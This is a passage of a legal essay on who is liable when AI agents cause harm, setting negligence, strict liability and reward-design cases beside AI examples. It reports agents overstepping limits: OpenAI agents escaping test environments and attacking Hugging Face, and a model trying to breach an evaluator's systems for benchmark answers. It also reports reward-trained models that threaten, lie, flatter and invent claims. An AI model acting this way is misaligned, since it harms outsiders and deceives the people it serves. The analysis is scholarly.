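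But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The debtor could therefore claim for her illness, a side effect, but not for the rent money, which the agent was trying to get. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use the directive. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, a tracker for lawyers, notes that it is still unsettled how courts will apply such rules to particular failures by agents.

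### The CLAIM Act

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the bill's aim in the same way.

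American law serves third parties worst here, because a debtor, or a company like Hugging Face, has no contract with the developer. How much a statute could help them depends on which obstacles it removes. If Congress set a clear duty of care, debtors who lost only money would still need it to allow claims for purely financial loss. If the available precautions were only partly effective, victims would also need a more generous rule on causation.

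### Dangerous activities and dangerous animals

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble, even if he took every reasonable precaution. American courts generally apply this rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil would extend it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

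Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. As another example, he cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to breach the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark.

Whether the rule fits depends on how one describes the activity. Using AI is now too common to qualify, and ordinary care can mostly prevent a debt-collection agent's threats. Running hundreds of agents that are skilled at hacking, with their usual safeguards off, is much less common. But OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, which suggests that care can greatly reduce the risk. A court that accepted the comparison with dynamite would also have to extend the rule from physical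 harm to stolen data.

The rules for animals may fit better. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner, unlike a tiger's, is strictly liable only if the dog was dangerous in a way unusual for dogs, he knew or had reason to know this, and that danger caused the injury. An owner who knew that his dog bites is liable if it gets out and bites someone, even if he had built a better fence.

A developer that has seen its agent threaten 11% of practice debtors is like an owner who knows that his dog bites. OpenAI had likewise seen its agents break into its own systems before it restarted the tests. If the law held developers liable for known dangers even when they took care, OpenAI could no longer rely on its best answer to the charge of recklessness, that it had fixed the weaknesses it found. A developer would also gain little by leaving its logs unread, since having reason to know of the danger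 is enough for liability.

OpenAI could reply that its agents' behaviour wasn't unusual, because other companies' agents had also escaped their test environments. But it would then come close to admitting that such agents are more like tigers than dogs. A stronger reply is that these rules cover animals and physical injury, and courts may well leave it to legislators to extend them to software.

### The case for strict liability

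In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) notes that AI developers create risks that fall mainly on other people. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax suits carbon emissions because it is easier to estimate the average harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide than to work out which tonne harmed whom. Weil expects harm from AI to be hard to estimate in advance but easier to trace afterwards, and so better suited to liability.

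Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for better precautions. Under negligence, the debt collector's developer can ignore the last 110 threats, because a further check would cost $400,000, more than it would save. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay $55,000 for those threats, so it would be worth inventing a check that stops most of them for $30,000. Weil adds that courts would find strict liability easier to apply, since they wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

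Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in cases of smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

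The $2 billion figure is too low if such near misses don't always happen or don't always reach court. If a company expects to face this penalty only one time in ten, the award has to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are too rare. Punitive damages could deter harms up to 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times larger if there are ten.

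Present law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also suggests paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund, which would at least answer the complaint that a few victims would get a fortune for a disaster that never happened.

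### Innovation, bankruptcy and the defence of existing law

Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only where the risks outweigh the benefits, when society should want developers to slow down. His reply works if the developer receives most of the benefit. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $10 million, give the public another $30 million of benefits that nobody pays for, and do $15 million of harm. Society would be $25 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would drop the project because it would lose $5 million. Weil would use grants, tax credits or prizes to solve this. That works in principle, but the government would have to pay the right amount to the right projects, and a developer would face the liability whether or not the money arrived.

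When a company could go bankrupt, strict liability can give it less reason to take care than negligence does. Suppose the debt collector's developer has only $850,000. Under negligence, it buys the two worthwhile checks for $800,000, because that leaves it with $50,000 and skipping them would bankrupt it. Under strict liability, it would still owe the last 110 debtors a total of $55,000 after buying the checks. It would go bankrupt with or without them, so it has no financial reason to buy them. Slightly different numbers could change the result, but the problem is general because a company can't lose more than it has.

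Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that expected to pay for threats would want to see the checks before selling a policy. A developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own couldn't release its model. This scheme requires estimating the largest harm a model is likely to cause, and Weil admits that doing so requires better ways of evaluating models. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and a victim may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in her country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

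Herbosch defends existing tort law more strongly. He thinks AI's unpredictability and opacity resemble problems courts have already handled in medicine and product cases, so the law needs refinement rather than an overhaul. Yet he concludes that developers should ideally be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, unless a well-informed deployer freely chose the risk or the agent brings large benefits to society. In the latter case, he would spread the cost more widely, for example through compulsory insurance.

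Herbosch and Weil therefore disagree more about how to change the law than about who should pay. Herbosch wants courts to treat inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, or to apply the test of a reasonable alternative design more rigorously. Courts could do either without new legislation. But neither change would help the last 110 debtors if they lost only money, because product liability would still exclude their claims.

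## Responsibility for what one rewards others for doing

Courts were dealing with badly designed rewards long before anyone trained a language model. Radio stations, app makers and employers have offered people rewards for results, and some of those people have harmed others while trying to earn the rewards. Whoever offered the reward usually didn't want the harm, so their position is much like that of the debt collector's developer.

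### A prize for getting there first

The classic American case is the Supreme Court of California's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). In July 1970, the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the city in a conspicuous red car and broadcast where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers in separate cars arrived too late at one stop and followed him toward the next. They competed for position at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed its driver.

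A jury awarded the driver's family $300,000 against Baime and the station's owner, RKO General. RKO appealed, arguing that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. The court replied that under this argument, the first victim of any danger would get no compensation. The disc jockey had also noticed cars following him from stop to stop. RKO then argued that it was entitled to assume other people would drive carefully. It normally would be, but the danger of this contest was that teenagers would drive badly to win it.

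RKO also warned that if it lost, a department store would be liable whenever shoppers hurried to a sale. The court replied that shoppers hurry only because the goods are scarce, whereas KHJ had set off a race on public roads and kept urging its listeners on. KHJ could have entertained them and sold its advertising with a safer contest. The court upheld the verdict.

### A prize that may not have existed

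In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before, one of the passengers had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which showed the user's speed on a photo. Snapchat also gave users trophies and other recognition without telling them how to earn them. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that many users believed a photo taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

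According to the trial court's order in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2020), the parents argued that it made no difference whether such a reward existed, because users had no way of knowing that it didn't. They alleged that Snap should have known what its users believed from news reports, a petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings didn't work.

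The trial court dismissed the claim under Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating internet companies as the publishers of what their users post. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). It reasoned that the parents were complaining about a filter and a reward system that Snap had designed, not about anyone's post. The trial court then found that the parents had adequately alleged that the design caused the crash, according to *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The courts did not decide in these rulings whether the design actually caused the crash.

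The Hugging Face agents also acted on a mistaken belief about what would earn a reward. If the parents' argument is sound, the designer of a test has to consider what those taking it are likely to believe, as well as how it is actually scored. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified weakness, but such an instruction is a poor defence if the company has reason to know that agents ignore it.

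### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff high sales targets for accounts and other products, and people who missed them risked losing their jobs. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By 2016, the bank had fired about 5,300 people over this. In 2020, it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that top managers of its branch business had known since 2002 about the practice, which staff called "gaming", and had known that the targets were making it worse.

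Because Wells Fargo settled, no court ruled on whether the targets themselves were unlawful. An employer often has to pay for its employees' wrongs even if it set no such targets, but the targets made it much harder for the bank to blame a few dishonest people.

In all three cases, the argument for holding the reward's designer responsible is that the reward made the harmful conduct foreseeable and the designer could have changed it. Snap could have switched off the filter at driving speed, and Wells Fargo could have counted only accounts that customers went on to use. The debt collector's developer could likewise have foreseen the lies and deducted points for them.

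But almost any reward encourages some unwanted behaviour, and the court's remarks about department stores suggest where liability should stop. A developer that rewards short answers may end up with an agent that occasionally leaves out a useful detail, much as a store that holds a sale may end up with shoppers hurrying to it. Rewarding an agent only for the money it gets out of frightened people is more like holding the race.

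### Inviting someone and training something

Baime was liable alongside the radio station, and Sentner settled for the limit of his insurance. Either of them could have let the red car go, as most of KHJ's listeners presumably did. A prize gives a person a reason to do something, which she can weigh against other reasons, whereas a reward signal changes how likely an agent is to do it. The debt-collection agent came to threaten people because the algorithm had strengthened that behaviour, not because it considered an offer of points and decided to accept.

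This seems to increase the trainer's responsibility in two ways. First, the trainer has nobody to share it with. Suppose a jury blamed a radio station for 60% of a crash and a teenage driver for 40%. If the driver were an AI agent, it couldn't pay its 40%, so a company or the victim would have to bear that part of the loss.

A trainer also has far more control than KHJ had. Before releasing an agent, a developer can run it thousands of times in private, see when it causes harm, and adjust the reward. KHJ couldn't test its contest this way before going on air.

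Wells Fargo falls somewhere in between. Its employees could refuse to open fake accounts, but those who refused were more likely to miss their targets and leave. So over the years the bank probably selected for people willing to cheat, much as training selects for attempts that score well.

The main objection is that a training score, unlike a prize, may not be an invitation. Someone who offers a prize normally has to announce what it is for, so he knows what he is encouraging. A training score can strengthen a habit that nobody has noticed, such as the debt collector's remarks about people's employers. It seems odd to say that a developer encouraged something it did not know about, and unfair to blame the developer more than a radio station that openly sent teenagers chasing a car.

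However, a prize can reward something its sponsor hasn't noticed. After the crash, Sentner paused to tell a police officer about it, drove on, caught up with the disc jockey and collected a cash prize. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the station knew about the crash when it paid him. The station was liable because the danger was foreseeable, whether or not anyone had noticed it.

The trainer's greater control is therefore a good reason to expect it to check more, and to make it pay a larger share of the damages when it hasn't checked. Whether the trainer acted deliberately still depends on what its staff knew, not on how much control it had. If nobody could have predicted a harmful habit or found it by reasonable checking, the comparison with *Weirum* fails, and the victim would need some form of strict liability to recover damages.

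### How much of the behaviour comes from the reward

The argument that the reward forms the agent is also only partly true, since a language model learns a great deal before reward training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this for flattery in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small models whose developers had released a copy from each main stage of training. They measured how often each copy agreed with the user's opinions, was too affirming when it gave advice, and abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

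Most of the flattery was there before the models were trained on human preferences. After training to imitate example conversations, every model already scored at least 92% as high on every measure of flattery as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Later training sometimes added more. OLMo 3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% in its final version, which had also been trained with rewards on tasks with checkable answers.

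If these findings hold for larger models, a claimant who blames the reward for a chatbot's flattery may be blaming the wrong design decision. That wouldn't necessarily help the developer, because developers also choose the example conversations, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their results therefore shift responsibility from users' preferences to companies' decisions.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, puts more weight on the reward and calls flattery a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. OpenAI's experience supports this. When it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o in spring 2025, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Both accounts can be right, because a model may pick up a tendency from text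 and example conversations while the reward determines how strong it becomes.

### Training models to sell, persuade and bargain

Several experiments have measured what happens when the reward is an audience's approval or a sale. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities voted on them. The researchers then trained the model on the winner. They did the same with campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used a separate model to check the results for false or harmful content.

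The table gives the results for the more successful of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
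| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, and nearly tripled in one. It became less common in the other row, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

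Some of the paper's headline figures are easy to misread. Its summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3%, misrepresentation rose by less than 6%. The absolute increases in misleading sales pitches are also small. A rise from 2.3% to 2.6% is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, though a company that sent 100,000 pitches would mislead about 300 more customers.

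A newer experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported after each speech how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

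With a juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 rounds. The number of claims it made up also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The habit spread to tasks it hadn't trained on, such as persuading someone to view a house.

Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. In some cases the model used a tactic even though its reasoning had identified it as forbidden. In other cases it didn't recognise that claims it had made up were false, and it became worse at this with training. A claimant who has to prove that somebody knew a statement was false would struggle if such a model had made the statement.

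Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 points for each type of unacceptable tactic used in a trial, so that

reward = change in the juror's probability − 0.3 × (number of types used)

with the format bonus left out. An invented fact therefore paid only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. This cut the use of unacceptable tactics by more than half, but the models became less persuasive than those trained without the deduction. The deduction had less effect on false claims than on pressure and threats. One reason may be that it applied once per type of tactic, so a second invented fact cost nothing extra. A company that copied this reward for a debt collector would do better to deduct points for every lie.

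In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two models bargain over ordinary goods such as rice and soap, and trained one of them by rewarding it for profit. A judging model rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Training lowered the buyer's honesty score by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. In one version, the trained seller charged buyers more, on average, than they would have paid on the open market.

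The researchers trained only one fairly small model for this, and different judging models gave different scores. The five models they tested without this training, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, were already fairly misleading, scoring between about 1 and 1.3 when they had more information than the other side.

These experiments all used simulated audiences or opponents, and the trained models are much weaker than today's best, so a court can't use the numbers to estimate how often a commercial sales agent will lie. The results are better evidence that such lying is foreseeable. Now that several studies like these have been published, a developer that rewards an agent only for sales can hardly say that it couldn't have expected the agent to lie. The Old Bailey experiment also shows a change to the reward that would have helped, though it would have made the agent less persuasive.

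### K.G.M. v. Meta

Lawyers have begun to make similar arguments about products that companies optimise for engagement, the time and attention people give them. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first such case to reach a jury when she sued over Instagram and YouTube in Los Angeles. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed recommendations, beauty filters and notifications for her anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

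Her case involved two kinds of reward. The companies allegedly designed their systems to hold users' attention, and those systems offered users small rewards for coming back. As in *Lemmon*, the companies relied on Section 230. According to Hilbert, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not design decisions such as maximising engagement.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, according to Fortune (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. The jury also found malice, which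 in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, which is close to recklessness.

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came largely from her life at home, and YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

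Of these cases, this verdict comes closest to holding a company liable for what it rewarded a machine for doing. But the jury's reported findings concern each platform's design or operation in general, and don't establish how much of the harm came from recommendation systems trained to increase engagement and how much from the filters or notifications. A jury verdict also doesn't bind other courts, though this one could influence the outcome of thousands of similar lawsuits, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

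### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the service's owner, Character Technologies. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep users talking, and had offered them to children without proper safeguards. The accusation is that an objective of intimate, continuing conversation made such harm foreseeable among vulnerable users, even though, as Hilbert notes, nobody had given the chatbot the objective of encouraging suicide.

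Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's words and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and she allowed most of the claims to proceed. Google denied designing or running the service, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Gervais and Nay report that the court later refused to certify an early appeal.

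In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design caused Sewell's death or what part any training for engagement played in it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that over months of conversation, GPT-4o discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI designed the model to keep users engaged by remembering personal details and agreeing with what they said, and cut safety testing short to release the model before a Google product. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. In October 2025, they amended the complaint to accuse the company of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had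 relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's claims about the design and its effects remain allegations.

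To hold OpenAI responsible for what it rewarded, the Raines would have to connect its rewards with GPT-4o's responses to their son, Adam. OpenAI has admitted that one reward made an update to GPT-4o too flattering, but it released that update about two weeks after Adam died. The family would need evidence that earlier rewards had a similar effect. An expert could look for it by comparing copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did with models whose developers publish such copies. OpenAI doesn't publish its own, so the Raines would have to get them through the court.

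## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A developer can teach an agent a bad habit, but the harm usually happens while another business is using the agent. The law has several ways to hold one party liable for what another has done, and in the debt collector's case most of them would make the collection company liable.

### Answering for an agent's work

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, and it can cover conduct that the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, against the company's written orders. The court held that the company was still liable if the driver was doing its business rather than pursuing some purpose of his own.

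The debt collector's threats would probably pass this test, because they are a forbidden way of doing the assigned job. If the agent had used a debtor's bank details to rent computing power for itself, the company could argue that this was unrelated to collecting debts. Habits that training strengthens because they help with a task mostly fall within the scope of that task.

Because an AI agent isn't a person, a court would have to extend the rule to cover it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two other ways to hold the company liable, both based on its own carelessness. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, for example by giving it a job it is unfit for, even if it does other jobs well. Negligent supervision means failing to monitor the agent afterwards. If an agent passes parts of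 its work to other agents and chooses them badly, Gabison and Xian would usually treat that as negligent supervision.

The closely related doctrine of negligent entrustment covers someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person unfit to use it, such as a man who lends his car to a drunk friend. A debt collection company that gives an untested agent access to 100,000 debtors has done something similar.

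All these rules depend on who was in charge of the agent when it did the harm. The collection company chose the agent, gave it a job, and could have read its conversations or switched it off. The developer's main contribution, training the agent, came earlier. Hilbert thinks agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, applies clearly to the deployer, but finds it unclear how those rules extend to the developer. To hold the developer liable, a debtor usually has to prove that the developer itself was careless or that its product was defective.

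*Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946) suggests that the developer may be easier to hold liable than this implies. A harbour board in Liverpool hired out a crane with its driver, who injured a man. The hirers had told the driver what to lift but not how to work the controls. The House of Lords held that the board was still the driver's employer and had to pay, despite a term to the contrary in its contract with the hirers.

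The collection company likewise tells its agent which debts to collect, while the developer's training determines how it talks to people. But the harbour board still paid the driver and could dismiss him. A developer has comparable power if it runs the agent on its own servers, because it can retrain or withdraw the agent at any time, but not if it has sold a copy and has no further involvement.

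### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on this subject concerns software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a software company, and says he was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023, he sued Workday but not the employers.

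American discrimination laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Mobley argued that Workday itself, not its software, was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin found this plausible because employers had allegedly given Workday part of their traditional job of choosing whom to reject.

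The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged that Workday, the software's maker, intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let only his disparate impact claims continue. These claims concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, regardless of intent.

In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over, which allowed them to be told about the age claim and join it. The burden of proof for this step is fairly low, and courts look harder at the evidence later (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). On 22 June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the claims in an amended complaint (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the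 plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, and that employers made all the decisions. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable, so Hilbert overstates the outcome in writing that the company "was held liable".

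Workday's strongest legal objection to being treated as an employer's agent may be that the employer can't see how the software ranks people, so it is hard to say that the employer controls Workday's work. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, check the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. But almost any customer can cancel a contract, and an electricity company doesn't become its customers' agent because they can cancel.

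Chang's second point is more persuasive. Whether a software maker is the employer's agent depends on whether the employer has handed over the decision. A company whose software rejects people before any human has seen their applications is an agent. Chang would still treat the maker as an agent where recruiters have the final say but almost never disagree with the software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent, because the employer has made the decision itself.

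If the developer of the AI debt collector runs the conversations itself as a service, it looks more like Workday than a spreadsheet maker. The comparison would matter most under laws that apply only to certain businesses, such as employers or debt collectors, because a developer can be liable for its own negligence without being anyone's agent.

### Five layers and three questions

Hilbert offers a way to compare the parties without first deciding which branch of law applies. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, each involving choices by identifiable people.

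| Layer | What people choose | In the debt-collection case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What to reward | The developer rewards money recovered and deducts nothing for lies |
| 1. Training | Data, methods and corrections | The developer leaves the reward unchanged as threats rise from 2% to 11% |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, audience, instructions and safeguards | The company puts the agent in touch with 100,000 debtors |
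| 3. Use | The particular task | The clerk hands over the accounts |
| 4. Later oversight | Whether to look for harm and act on it | The company reads only the recovery figures |

He then asks three questions about each layer:

- Attribution: what did this party choose to do, and what did it know or should it have known?
- Causation: did its choice cause the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative have made it less likely?
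- Apportionment: how large is its share compared with everyone else's?

The developer does badly on the first two questions. The collection company does somewhat better, because it didn't know about the threats, though it could easily have found them. The clerk's responsibility depends on facts the case has left open. Suppose several debtors rang her to ask whether the police were coming, and she didn't tell anyone about the calls.

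No formula determines how to divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user. The reward training accounts for about 82% of the threats and the deployment for all of them, so the parties' contributions add up to more than 100%. Hilbert accepts that the layers influence one another and that a court has to divide responsibility by a rule instead of calculating it. In practice, a jury weighs how much each party contributed and how badly it behaved, then picks percentages that seem fair.

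Responsibility is easier to divide in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It couldn't reduce its share by blaming a careless customer, though a court could reduce the damages if it found that Hugging Face's own security had been careless.

### When one party can't pay

Suppose 2,000 of the threatened debtors sue together, and the clerk who handled their accounts was a freelancer, so her share of responsibility is separate from the collection company's. The debtors lost $500 each, or $1 million in total. The court allows claims for lost money and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the company and 10% to the clerk. If all three can pay, the debtors receive $600,000 from the developer, $300,000 from the company and $100,000 from the clerk, and get all their money back.

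If the collection company is insolvent and uninsured, the amount the debtors can recover depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the debtors can demand the whole amount from any defendant, who may then try to recover the other defendants' shares from those defendants.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
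|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $600,000 | $900,000, after the clerk has paid her share |
| Collection company pays | $0 | $0 |
| Clerk pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Debtors receive | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each debtor receives | $350 | $500 |

Some places would instead divide the missing $300,000 between the remaining defendants in proportion to their shares. The developer would then pay about $857,000 and the clerk about $143,000. But a freelance clerk probably doesn't have even $100,000. If she pays nothing, the debtors get $600,000 under several liability, while under joint and several liability the developer pays them the full $1 million.

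Somebody has to bear the loss when a customer fails. Placing it on the developer, which will call this unfair, is easier to justify than leaving it with the debtors, who did nothing wrong. The developer chose its customer and could have insisted that it carry insurance. Joint and several liability is harder to defend when the party with money has a small share of the responsibility. If the user were a wealthy bank that was 10% responsible, the debtors could collect the whole million from it.

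California combines the two rules. Careless defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for harm such as distress. If $800,000 of the debtors' $1 million were for financial losses and $200,000 for distress, they would recover all of the $800,000 and 70% of the $200,000, or $940,000 in total. A defendant who caused the harm intentionally can't use this limit, so a developer whose rubric awarded points for mentioning arrest could owe the full amount for distress as well.

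When shares are uncertain, Hilbert points to American toxic-waste cleanup law, which makes each polluter prove that it owes less. He also suggests pooled funds, like the one funded by a tax on each vaccine dose. Such a fund could cover an insolvent deployer's share, but it suits rare injuries better than common ones. The debt collector's fund would need a levy of $55 per conversation to cover all $5.5 million of harm from 100,000 conversations.

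### California's AB 316

Companies have tried to put part of the blame on their software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

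California's AB 316 applies to civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute covers all three parties in the debt-collection case, and a jury has no reason to assign a share of responsibility to the agent itself.

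The statute leaves most other arguments open. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The debt collector's developer can't argue that the agent decided by itself to threaten people, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the threats or that the collection company should have caught them.

If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to attack an outsider, but much of its evidence would be about how independently they behaved. Judges will have to stop lawyers from using the permitted argument to make the forbidden one. AB 316 doesn't create a duty of care or include a rule for dividing the damages.

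### Contracts that move the risk

The parties can agree among themselves who will bear a loss. Chang notes that Workday negotiates indemnity clauses, promises by one party to cover another's losses, with more than 10,000 business customers. Chang thinks these clauses address the fear that liability would cripple software companies, because the law only has to set a default that the parties can then change. Gabison and Xian make a similar argument, but add that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable for what.

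Such a clause doesn't bind the victims. Suppose the collection company had promised to cover all of the developer's losses. The debtors could still collect from the developer, which would then seek reimbursement from the company. A solvent company would end up paying the developer's entire $600,000 despite having had no say in the reward, but if the company were insolvent, the developer would recover little or nothing.

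Contracts work best when both sides can judge the risk and bargain over it. But a large developer may offer a small business standard terms and refuse to change them, and only the developer has seen the training logs. If the developer can use those terms to pass on the cost of threats, it has less reason to prevent them. Requiring it to disclose the 11% rate before sale would help, since the buyer could then demand a lower price, a better agent or a different clause.

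### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's parameters, also called its weights, so that anyone can run a copy. Chang argues that a publisher isn't legally the agent of an employer who downloads its model, because the employer hasn't delegated anything to the publisher. On this view, the agency argument used in *Mobley* doesn't apply to the publisher, but the publisher may still have been careless in training the model.

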